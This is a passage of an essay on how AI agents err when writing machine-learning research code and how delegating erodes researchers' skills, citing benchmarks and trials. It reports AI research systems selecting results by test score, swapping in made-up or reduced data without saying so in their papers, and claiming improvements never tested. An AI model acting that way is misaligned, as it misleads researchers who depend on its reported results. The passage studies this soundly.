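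The comparison with a colleague is a weaker reason not to learn that layer. Supervisors rely on students to say when an instruction is unclear and to remember later why they did something. In Mitsui's tasks, the models filled gaps in the instructions without marking them, and reviews rarely found them afterwards. A supervisor also has to know what a sound experiment looks like to ask the right questions.

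### What Karpathy has stopped remembering

Karpathy, who in 2016 told students to learn the backward pass, has since described what to delegate and what to keep. In an interview at an investors' event (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), he calls agents "intern entities" that are a bit fallible and slightly random. He says he had used them for about a year and corrected their code, but from December 2025 the code came out fine, and he couldn't remember when he had last corrected any.

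He no longer remembers whether a function's argument is `keepdims` or `keep_dim`, or `dim` or `axis`. NumPy and PyTorch differ on such names, and an agent's recall is better than his. But he thinks that a researcher still has to know how tensors, the arrays that hold a network's numbers, share memory. A tensor can be a view, which reads existing numbers in a new arrangement without copying them:

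```python
x = torch.arange(6)      # 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
v = x.view(2, 3)         # the same memory, read as 2 rows of 3
v[0, 0] = 100
print(x[0])              # tensor(100)
```

When `v` is a view of `x`, changing `v` changes `x`, because both share the same numbers. Karpathy's reason for knowing this is efficiency, since copying tensors needlessly wastes memory. It can also matter for correctness. For example, the encoder weights that stayed frozen on Apple computers were a view of another tensor. Someone who had never heard of views would have had trouble understanding the cause, let alone finding it.

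The distinction is less clear than it sounds. Karpathy also lists `reshape`, `permute` and `transpose` among the things he has forgotten, but they are not interchangeable. If the rows of an array are (0, 1, 2) and (3, 4, 5), reshaping it to three rows gives (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5), while transposing it gives (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 5). Both results have the same shape, so a program that uses the wrong one may run without an error. Karpathy warned about this confusion in his 2019 recipe. He presumably means that he has forgotten which name goes with which operation, not that the operations differ. An agent can supply the name, but the researcher still has to know that the choice of operation needs checking.

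The mistake Karpathy describes in the interview comes from a web app rather than tensor code. He had an agent build MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment service. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two services would not get the credits they had paid for. A test that used the same address for both would have passed. Karpathy concludes that people have to be in charge of the specification, and here it should have required a unique ID for each user.

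### Five predictions

If the framework episode is a good guide, we should be able to use it to predict how delegated experiments go wrong. The table lists five predictions, what in that episode each is based on, and a result that would count against each.

| Prediction | Basis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors cost the most | BLOOM's developers took 10 days to notice that copies of layers had drifted apart | Researchers lose more to crashes and obviously bad results |
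| Silent errors gather in unusual work | Framework defaults suit standard networks and fail when a researcher removes normalization | Standard experiments contain as many silent errors as new methods |
| Better tools close the common errors | Scaled starting weights and a ready-made Huber loss removed known traps | Newer agents make the same mistakes as often on the same tasks |
| People who know the layer below diagnose faster | The formulas for one neuron narrow down the cause of a zero gradient | With planted faults to find, people who understand the code do no better |
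| Part of the time saved returns as diagnosis | Spolsky's two weeks, and Simon's days of changing settings | Total time per correct experiment falls as much as the time spent writing code |

The differences between agents and frameworks strengthen the prediction about the harm from silent errors. An agent reads an error message and tries again, so crashes often disappear before the researcher learns of them. The faults that reach the researcher are then mostly those that produced no error message.

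The differences most weaken the prediction about unusual work. A framework leaks when its fixed defaults don't suit the network, but an agent can go wrong wherever a request leaves a choice open, and ordinary experiments are full of such choices. The checkpoint mistake can happen with a standard image classifier, and Mitsui's tasks were beginners' exercises. There is still a reason to expect some concentration of mistakes in unusual work. Karpathy argues that models are strongest where AI companies could check the answers automatically during training and cared enough to do so, and that they struggle elsewhere. He was puzzled that a model able to reorganize 100,000 lines of code would also advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wanted to wash his car. So agents may choose wrong techniques mainly in unusual work, but settle open choices badly in all kinds of work.

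Better tools should prevent many errors, as better framework defaults did. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. A better agent could also learn the usual conventions, such as using validation data to choose checkpoints. But some choices depend on what the researcher wants to know, and no general improvement can supply that. The agent could ask, but asking doesn't always help. Richter and Papadakis found that one round of clarifying questions made models settle on a wrong interpretation more often, because the questions could miss the point that mattered.

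When something visibly breaks, knowing the layer below should matter less than it did with frameworks, because an agent can now do much of the diagnosis for someone who doesn't understand the code. When nothing looks wrong, it should matter about as much as before, because someone has to suspect a problem before asking the agent to look. A trial could separate the two cases by giving both groups an agent and planting faults, half of which give no visible sign. Nobody has run a trial like this for backpropagation.

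The prediction about time is also weaker than it was. Diagnosis in two hours instead of two or three days is a large saving, but some of that time may be lost elsewhere, because Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but staff polled in March typically estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. The gap between eight and four could come from time spent checking and correcting code, from longer-winded code, or from the parts of research that involve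 no code, so these figures don't show how much of the saved time goes to checking and correcting.

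## Errors measured in research code written by AI

Three of the five predictions directly concern errors: that silent errors do the most harm, that they are concentrated in unusual work, and that better tools eliminate the common ones. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often AI agents get experiments wrong, mostly with models that now have newer versions. A few measurements separate silent errors from loud ones, which stop the program, and others can be sorted the same way with a little work.

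### Programs that stop and programs that run the wrong experiment

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks based on 51 papers from two leading machine learning conferences. For each task, an agent received a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code without the relevant scripts. It had 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. The original code and results served as the correct answer, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model, did most of the grading. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best agent got everything right, including code that ran, in 0.5% of cases.

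Kon and colleagues also classified what went wrong. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

| Phase | Failure | Share | Stops the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Wrong environment or missing libraries | 29.4% | Yes |
| Execution | Errors in scripts and files | 23.8% | Yes |
| Execution | Missing setup script | 7.0% | Yes |
| Execution | Errors in array operations | 3.2% | Yes |
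| Implementation | Essential component missing | 39.7% | Often not |
| Design | Experimental variables missing or misclassified | 16.1% | No |
| Design | Irrelevant steps added | 7.6% | No |
| Conclusion | Content missing | 26.2% | No |
| Conclusion | Results misinterpreted | 19.7% | No |

The shares add up to far more than 100%, so they are probably shares within each phase. They don't show whether loud or silent errors were more common overall. In some of the silent errors, agents left out Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels to make a network more robust. The program still trains normally and reports an accuracy, but for a different method. In another case, an agent claimed, without having compared the two versions, that a change to a compressed model improved its performance.

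With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.2% of the programs that Kon and colleagues executed ran successfully, but only 14.9% both ran and implemented the right experiment, so more than half of the programs that ran were wrong. With o3-mini the figures were 15.0% and 2.9%, so about four in five of the programs that ran were wrong. Some agents also gave plausible answers without running the experiment.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, looked only at errors that stop a program. They asked three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini) to write the same 100 programs each and ran the results on clean machines. Of the 300 programs, 68.3% ran as delivered. Among those in Python, the usual language for machine learning research, 89.2% did. Most failures came from faulty code, such as bad syntax or wrong file paths, and repairs took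 15 minutes on average. These were ordinary programs, such as web servers and data analysis scripts, so the figures are weak evidence about research experiments, but they give a rough idea of how long it takes to fix an error that stops a program.

Newer models have probably made both sets of figures for loud errors out of date. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and thousands of dollars of computation to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical obstacle themselves except a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them, which needed a person. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, for example, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked their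 collaborators whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would.

Part of the improvement must come from the longer time limit, since six days is over 200 times as long as 40 minutes. Still, a result like 0.5% from the agents of early 2025 is not a reliable indication of what a current agent can get to run.

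### Reimplementing a method from its paper

A researcher who wants a baseline often has to rebuild someone else's method from its description, as the programmers who misread the DQN paper did. Benchmarks for this task give an agent a paper or part of one and test the code it writes. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for research, collect the main results:

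- ResearchCodeBench has 212 tasks, each of which asks for code that implements a new machine learning idea. The best model solved 37.3%.
- SciReplicate-Bench has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing, and the best result was 39%.
- PaperBench covers 20 papers from ICML 2024, a large machine learning conference, and divides each into small parts that can earn credit separately, from setting up the software to reproducing the results.

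ResearchCodeBench also separates the two kinds of error. According to Kong and colleagues, 58.6% of the errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour. If that share holds for the best model, which failed on 62.7% of the tasks, then

$$0.627 \times 0.586 \approx 0.37$$

or about 37% of its programs ran and were wrong. It would have produced a silently wrong program about as often as a correct one. A researcher who kept every program that ran would have had roughly even odds.

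All three benchmarks date from 2025, and current models would very likely score higher. The proportion of silent errors is less certain to fall. Agents mainly fix errors that produce a message, so a better agent could make fewer errors in total, with a larger share of them silent.

### Choices that flatter a result

A program can also implement its method correctly and still produce a misleading number, as in the earlier example of reporting the best of 20 checkpoints. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults of this kind: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only a flattering measure of success, and selecting results by their test scores. Both systems can take a machine learning project from a research question to a finished paper.

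Luo and colleagues invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. The data are sequences of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether each sequence is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the experimenters controlled the data, they knew what results an honest experiment would produce.

| Fault | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
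|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | Picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of selections | Took 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth when it could see the best known scores, and 18% when it couldn't |
| Leaked test data | No leak, but replaced or cut down the data in 2 of 20 runs | No leak, but did so in 5 of 20 runs |
| Flattering measure | Choice depended on which measure the request listed first | Used neither of the two specified measures in 16 of 40 runs |
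| Selection by test score | Yes | Yes, strongly |

To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A method that had learned the true rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, and anything much higher would be suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.5% in another. It got these scores by running the experiment on a smaller sample or on made-up data, not by training on the test data, although the request included code for loading the full dataset. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs for one such substitution was faster training or prototyping. A researcher might do the same for a first trial, but would normally go back to the real data before reporting a result. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the substitution, so a reader would have taken the score for a result on the full dataset.

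To test how AI systems select among versions of a project, Luo and colleagues used five versions that ranked in the same order in training, validation and testing. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The reversal should have changed nothing, because a sound procedure ignores test scores when it chooses. But The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing that version to choosing it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%.

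Both systems used models that are now old, so the measured rates are out of date. The selection fault, however, occurs because both systems show the test scores to the component that decides which result to pursue. A better model might ignore the scores, but the reliable remedy is for developers to keep them out of that step. The same applies to a researcher who asks an agent to improve a method and lets it see the test accuracy after every attempt.

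### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues also measured how well such faults can be found afterwards. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. They asked a language model from Google to judge whether each project had the fault, once from the finished paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
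|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was practically useless, which makes sense because the evidence of how the system chose its result is in the results it left out of the paper.

The figures with logs and code are less encouraging than they look, because real projects are not split evenly. The auditor caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. Suppose one project in ten has a given fault. The share of flagged projects that really have it is then

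$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.783}{0.1 \times 0.783 + 0.9 \times 0.300} \approx 0.22$$

so nearly four alarms in five would be false, and someone would have to read the code to tell which. The auditor also had instructions describing the fault to look for, which a researcher who suspects nothing doesn't have. And since neither system leaked data or deliberately misused a measure, Luo and colleagues had to plant those faults by hand. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Nobody tested human auditors, who might do better with the paper and would certainly take longer with the logs.

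### The claim that AI-written code fails quietly

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, makes a broader claim, that AI-written code tends to fail quietly. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and Parris suggests that raters punish a program that crashes more than one that returns a wrong value. Training would then favour code that hides its failures. In an experiment, such code could look like this:

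```python
correct, total = 0, 0
for question, answer in test_set:
    try:
        correct += parse(model(question)) == answer
        total += 1
    except Exception:
        continue
print(correct / total)
```

If the program can't read one of the model's replies, it skips the question instead of stopping. The line with `except` is there so that one unreadable reply doesn't end a long evaluation. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the model answers 700 correctly, and 100 replies are unreadable. The program reports 700 out of 900, or 77.8%. If it had counted unreadable replies as wrong, it would have reported 70%.

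Parris wrote a scanner that searches code for patterns like this one and ran it on 955 files written by AI agents and 955 written by people. It found 0.435 serious patterns per file in the AI-written code, 1.8 times the 0.242 in the human-written code. The largest difference was in catching errors too broadly, where the AI-written code failed 263 checks and the human-written code failed 185. The two groups were about equal on some other checks, and people did worse at supervising background tasks.

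Parris matched the AI-written and human-written files by programming language and size, but not by purpose. A web service has to survive bad input and a numerical library doesn't, so if agents write more web services, they will also write more error handling of every kind. Parris also took at most four human-written files from any one project, while the AI-written files came from only 135 projects, about seven from each. The results also depend heavily on which files are chosen. In an earlier comparison of 300 files per group, the AI-written and human-written Python files were practically equal, at 0.11 and 0.12 serious patterns per file. In the larger comparison, the human rate hardly changed (0.129) but the AI rate rose to 0.293. One human-written file in the earlier comparison contributed 22 of the 32 serious patterns that the scanner found in the human-written TypeScript.

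Parris acknowledges a more basic limitation. The scanner counts patterns in the text of a program, and some of them are deliberate and harmless. Nobody ran the files to see whether they concealed a failure. Parris also had a language model review some of the same code and found that it passed files the scanner had flagged, in two cases on every check. He takes this as a sign that models also overlook hidden failures when they review code. But no person checked which was right, so the result could equally mean that the scanner raises many false alarms.

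*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites another comparison, from 2025, in which 35% of AI-written code was less robust than human-written code. Over 90% of the weaknesses were missing checks for unusual cases, like the function that returned a negative volume for a negative radius. Mo argues that in research such bugs may produce wrong results without an obvious failure. This is plausible, but the 35% figure measures robustness, not wrong results.

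There is fair evidence that AI-written public code contains more error-hiding patterns than human-written code of the same language and length. The stronger claim, that AI-written research code fails quietly more often than human-written research code, remains untested. None of these files came from a sample of experiments. Parris's explanation also needs a test that compares models before and after training on human ratings, which he lists as future work.

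### Why the original authors rejected two papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a top machine learning conference. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data that differ from the data it was prepared for. Because the papers were not yet public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Authors from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

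On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. The reviewers mainly criticized design and judgement. In the personas paper, the traits that the agent studied looked hand-picked, and the training dataset was small, with little justification for its size. In the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

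The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to those that the original authors had first tried. They then gave them up after small tests. A calculation shows why this is a mistake even when the code is perfect. Suppose a new signal really raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, and the agent measures each version on its own 100 examples. The difference between the two measured accuracies varies by chance with a standard deviation of

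$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 points, nearly three times the effect. The usual significance test would detect the improvement in about one attempt in 15. To detect it four times out of five, the agent would need about 6,000 examples for each version. An agent that tests on 100 examples and writes "the signal does not help" has a program without bugs and a conclusion that the data can't support. Nor was money the obstacle, since both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

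In some ways, the agents did better than the worst fears about delegation would suggest. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' committed code and logs and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. In the personas project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own and dropped its main claim when the result overturned it. In the other project, when a new experiment seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But it made this check after a surprising result, and surprise also led Simon to discover his frozen weights. An error that agreed with the finding might well have gone uncorrected.

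The code review checked for misrepresentation rather than bugs, so the code may still have contained silent errors. The review shows only that such errors were not why the authors rejected the papers.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answer to the same question in mind. These are reasons to distrust a narrow rejection, but they give little reason to doubt scores of 1 and 2. The agents' own AI reviewers also never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the same objections. They differed in emphasis, listing the hand-picked examples among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the project on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer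 models, including Claude Opus 5.

### No error rate for people to compare with

None of these studies gives an error rate for people doing the same work, which would make the error rates for AI-written experiments easier to interpret. The benchmarks can't provide one because they treat the original researchers' code as the correct answer. People therefore score 100% by construction, and an agent that fixed a mistake in the original would lose marks. The studies of bugs in human-written code don't help much either, since they count only bugs that somebody noticed.

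Code written by people also contained errors, such as the repeated random numbers in PyTorch projects and the bugs in popular reinforcement learning programs. A silent error in an AI-written experiment is therefore not by itself evidence that delegating the work to AI made things worse.

A fair comparison would give researchers and agents the same written plan for an experiment and equal budgets, hide who wrote which program, and have other researchers search all the programs for faults. The search would take the most work, since it has to find errors that don't show in the results. Kirgis and colleagues come closest with their human and AI answers to the same question, but they compared finished papers, and their reviewers had written the human version.

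### How strongly the results bear on the predictions

Silent errors are predicted to do the most harm. There is moderate evidence that they are frequent, but almost none on how much harm they do. In EXP-Bench and ResearchCodeBench, a large part of the code that ran was wrong. Vangala and colleagues put the repair time for a loud error at about 15 minutes, but nobody has measured the harm from a silent one, which depends on how long it stays hidden and what other researchers build on it.

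Evidence on whether silent errors are more common in unusual work is mixed. Kong and colleagues report that leading systems solved over 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, while the best scores on new research methods were below 40%. But the two kinds of task differ in more than novelty, and models may have seen some of the software problems in training. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, by contrast, the shape puzzle was new, but the systems went wrong on routine decisions that come up in every project, such as which datasets to use and whether to load all the data.

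For loud errors, the results support the prediction about better tools. The environment and script failures that stopped agents in early 2025 were minor obstacles for agents in 2026, though this evidence is indirect because the tasks and budgets differed. The runs with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol so far count against the prediction for faults of design and judgement, because two of the strongest models of their time, from different companies, failed in the same ways.

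The evidence for the remaining two predictions, which concern people, is only suggestive. A language model auditor with access to the code and logs found far more faults than one with only the paper. The layer below the result therefore does contain evidence of faults, but the experiment doesn't show that a researcher who knows the code would find them faster. The reviews of the two rejected papers are slightly more relevant, because people who had spent months on the question saw at once which weakness was fatal, while the AI reviewers only mentioned it in passing. As for time, Kirgis and colleagues note that grading an agent's work in depth takes an expert days, but they didn't measure how long the same experts would have needed to do the engineering themselves.

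## What researchers stop knowing when they do not write the code

Suppose an agent has written a program that trains a classifier on small pictures in ten classes, and the loss stays at 2.30 for the whole run. This function loads the pictures:

```python
def load_image(path):
    try:
        return read_image(path)
    except Exception:
        return torch.zeros(3, 32, 32)    # a blank picture
```

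The agent added the last two lines so that one damaged file wouldn't end a long run. But the program has the wrong folder name, so every file fails to load and the network trains on blank pictures.

Three researchers could be stuck on this run for different reasons. Ada never learned that 2.30 is the loss of pure guessing among ten classes, so she doesn't see that the network has learned nothing. Ben once knew this, but he has left his debugging to agents for two years and it no longer comes to mind. Chen knows it and suspects at once that no information about the pictures reaches the network, but she has never read `load_image`, so she doesn't know that the program can replace a picture with zeros.

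Chen's problem is by far the easiest to fix. She can print a few pictures, see the zeros and find the line of code responsible within minutes, while Ada and Ben have no particular reason to look at the pictures. The evidence also differs for each kind of loss.

| Loss | Who is most exposed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that never forms | People new to a method or tool | Randomized trials, mostly short |
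| A skill that fades | Experienced people who stop practising | A before-and-after comparison in medicine |
| Ignorance of one program | Anyone who delegates, however skilled | Anecdotes and testimony |

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the most relevant trial on skills that never form, with Anthropic's support, and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They invited 58 programmers from a crowd-work platform and paid each a flat 150 dollars. Of the 53 who finished, they excluded one who had overlooked part of the final quiz, leaving two groups of 26. All 52 wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio, the library used in the trial.

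Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts one job and works on others while it waits for the result. Research code often uses it to send many questions to a language model at once. After a warm-up without AI, the participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, some starting code and web search. One group also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution on request.

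Both groups then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, so nobody lost points for forgetting the kind of detail that Karpathy is happy to leave to agents.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give this difference as 17%, and Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the hand-coding group. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 4.15 points is 15.4% of the quiz and the chart in the same summary puts the hand-coding group at about 65%. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the hand-coding group would beat a random member of the AI group about 70% of the time. With so few people, the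 estimate is imprecise. The reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, or 4% to 27% of the quiz.

The AI group took about 23 minutes and the hand-coding group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four hand-coders ran out of time before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit probably made the gap look smaller than it was. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster and did even worse on the quiz. Many of the hand-coders in that pilot struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial.

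The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and it rests on few questions, but they have a plausible explanation. The median hand-coder ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user ran into one. Some of the errors taught people how Trio works, like this one:

```python
async def fetch(i):
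    await trio.sleep(1)
    return i

result = fetch(3)      # should be: await fetch(3)
```

Without `await`, the function never starts, so `result` holds an unstarted job instead of the number 3, and Python only prints a warning. Someone who has traced this warning to its cause will recognize it next time, but someone whose assistant puts `await` in the right place doesn't get that experience. The trial can't confirm that people learn this way, because Shen and Tamkin didn't control how many errors participants met.

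### Delegating code and asking about it

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
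| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the people who coded by hand. So nearly all of the AI group's deficit came from the people who handed over the coding or the debugging. The slowest and lowest-scoring of them kept asking the assistant to find the fault, much as a researcher might repeatedly paste the log of a failing run into a chat.

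Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't establish that delegators would score higher if they asked more questions. Someone who grasps Trio quickly is free to ask about concepts, while someone who is lost pastes in the error message. The groups are also tiny, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, considers them too small to support conclusions on their own. The table does show that people who had the assistant available didn't always score low.

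In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that about half of the AI users retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, which helps explain why the AI group saved so little time. Without them, he calculates, the AI group was 25% faster. Retyping didn't raise quiz scores, so copying code out by hand doesn't seem to teach people.

### What an hour with Trio says about experienced researchers

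Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more. At every level of experience, the hand-coders scored higher on average. The least experienced group had only four people, two with the assistant and two without, which is weak evidence for the suggestion in *Opinionated Read*, a critique on a programmer's blog, that the assistant saved these people time without lowering their quiz scores. A fairer reading is that long experience with Python doesn't teach people Trio if an assistant does the Trio part for them.

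The trial's finding applies best to researchers who are learning something new. Someone who has trained image classifiers for ten years and now delegates a first project in reinforcement learning is in much the same position as the participants. They may finish the project without learning how reinforcement learning usually goes wrong, as with the misplaced clip in DQN. The trial is much weaker evidence about the same person delegating another image classifier, because they already know enough to supervise that work. The quiz also tested only knowledge of a library, not knowledge of how an experiment should work, such as how to spot an unfair comparison or a leak of test data.

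As the critique notes, the quiz also came right after the tasks, so it can't show what people would have remembered a week later. The gap could have closed as everyone forgot, or widened if the hand-coders remembered more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, offers one hint from outside programming. It describes a trial in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

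The conditions were also unusual, because the participants were told to work as fast as possible and had no use for Trio afterwards. One AI user wrote that the time limit left less room than usual to build a mental model. A researcher has a stronger reason to learn, at least in principle, though a conference deadline may have much the same effect as the time limit. The assistant was also an old model that only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with coding agents, since an agent's user doesn't have to write a question for each piece of code. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

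Goedecke argues instead that people who work faster also see more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much per task, they learn more overall once they complete more than 1.33 times as many. The trial doesn't support this for full delegation. If quiz scores measure learning, the full delegators learned about 60% as much as the hand-coders, so they would have needed to complete about 1.7 times as many tasks to keep up. They finished in 19.5 minutes against the hand-coders' 25, which left time for only about 1.3 times as many. Current agents save far more time than that, but people may then learn almost nothing from each delegated task, so doing more of them would add little. Goedecke suspects that nothing really replaces working through a code base by hand.

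### Skills that fade without practice

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how the skills of people who run industrial plants fade. When engineers automate a process, they leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

Physical skills decline without use, so an operator who has only watched for years is no longer an experienced operator. Knowledge declines too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn which actions work by trying them and seeing the result. Yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something unusual has gone wrong. Monitoring is also hard, because people can't stay attentive for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge added that the first operators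 of an automated plant rely on skills they acquired while running it by hand, which their successors will have had no chance to learn.

A researcher who supervises agents has both jobs, and the agents fix most of the loud errors. In the past, a researcher might have fixed fifty easy bugs before encountering a frozen encoder like Simon's, and so got into the habit of comparing weights before and after an update. Someone who starts with agents encounters the frozen encoder first and may not think to check the weights.

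Plant operators had only minutes to act, but most researchers have more time. They can stop the run, read up on the method and ask an agent for possible causes. Stopping is expensive only for very large runs, such as BLOOM's. So Bainbridge's worry about slow reactions matters less here than her worry that people lose skills they don't practise, since pausing a run doesn't make up for lost practice.

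The best-known measurement of fading skill comes from medicine. Endoscopists look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that after clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious spots, the share of examinations without AI in which endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison is between two periods, so other changes, such as different patients, could account for some of the fall. Spotting a growth in a moving image also relies on trained perception, while much of debugging is reasoning, which may fade at a different speed.

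Other work suggests the opposite. Call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. They still read each suggestion and wrote to the customer themselves, so they kept practising, which may explain the difference. They are therefore a poor model for a researcher who reads only the final table. Neither case involves research code, and it is not known whether a skilled researcher gets worse at debugging over a year of delegating the coding.

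### The theory that a program's builders hold

Chen had all the necessary skill but couldn't explain her own program, a problem that the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur held that the main product of programming is the theory that programmers form while building a program, rather than the program text. By a theory he meant an ability rather than a document. People who have the theory of a program can explain which part of the real world each piece handles, say why each piece is the way it is, and see how to change it when the requirements change.

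One of Naur's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the computer. A second group set out to extend it with the full source code, the documentation and the original group's advice. Its proposals still kept bypassing facilities already built into the compiler and added patches that spoiled its design. The original group spotted this immediately and could suggest simple changes that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without that advice, patches had made the original structure ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone.

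In a training program, the missing theory can concern a single line:

```python
loss = loss / accumulation_steps
```

When training code accumulates gradients over several small batches, dividing each batch's mean loss by the number of batches gives the right average only if every batch contains the same number of tokens. This step caused the wrongly averaged losses in the Transformers library. Someone who wrote the line with that condition in mind will think of it when the loss behaves oddly on texts of varying length. Someone who reads the line later sees a division with no mention of the condition. If an agent wrote it, possibly nobody ever considered the condition.

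Naur's claim about rebuilding the theory now looks too strong. An agent can read a large code base in minutes, explain it and try things out, as Claude did with the crashing training jobs at Anthropic. But it is harder to recover why code was written a certain way than how it works. An agent can offer a sensible reason why `load_image` returns a blank picture, but that won't tell Chen whether blank pictures are acceptable in her experiment, because she never decided.

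Programmers now often call this cognitive debt, the gap between what a code base does and what the people responsible for it understand. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey with the best explanation of the term. Storey coached a student team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. This is one team, and student projects also failed before agents existed. But Willison describes the same experience in projects where he had agents add whole features and did not review the code. The features worked surprisingly well, he writes, but he got lost in his own software, and each new feature was harder to think about than the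 last.

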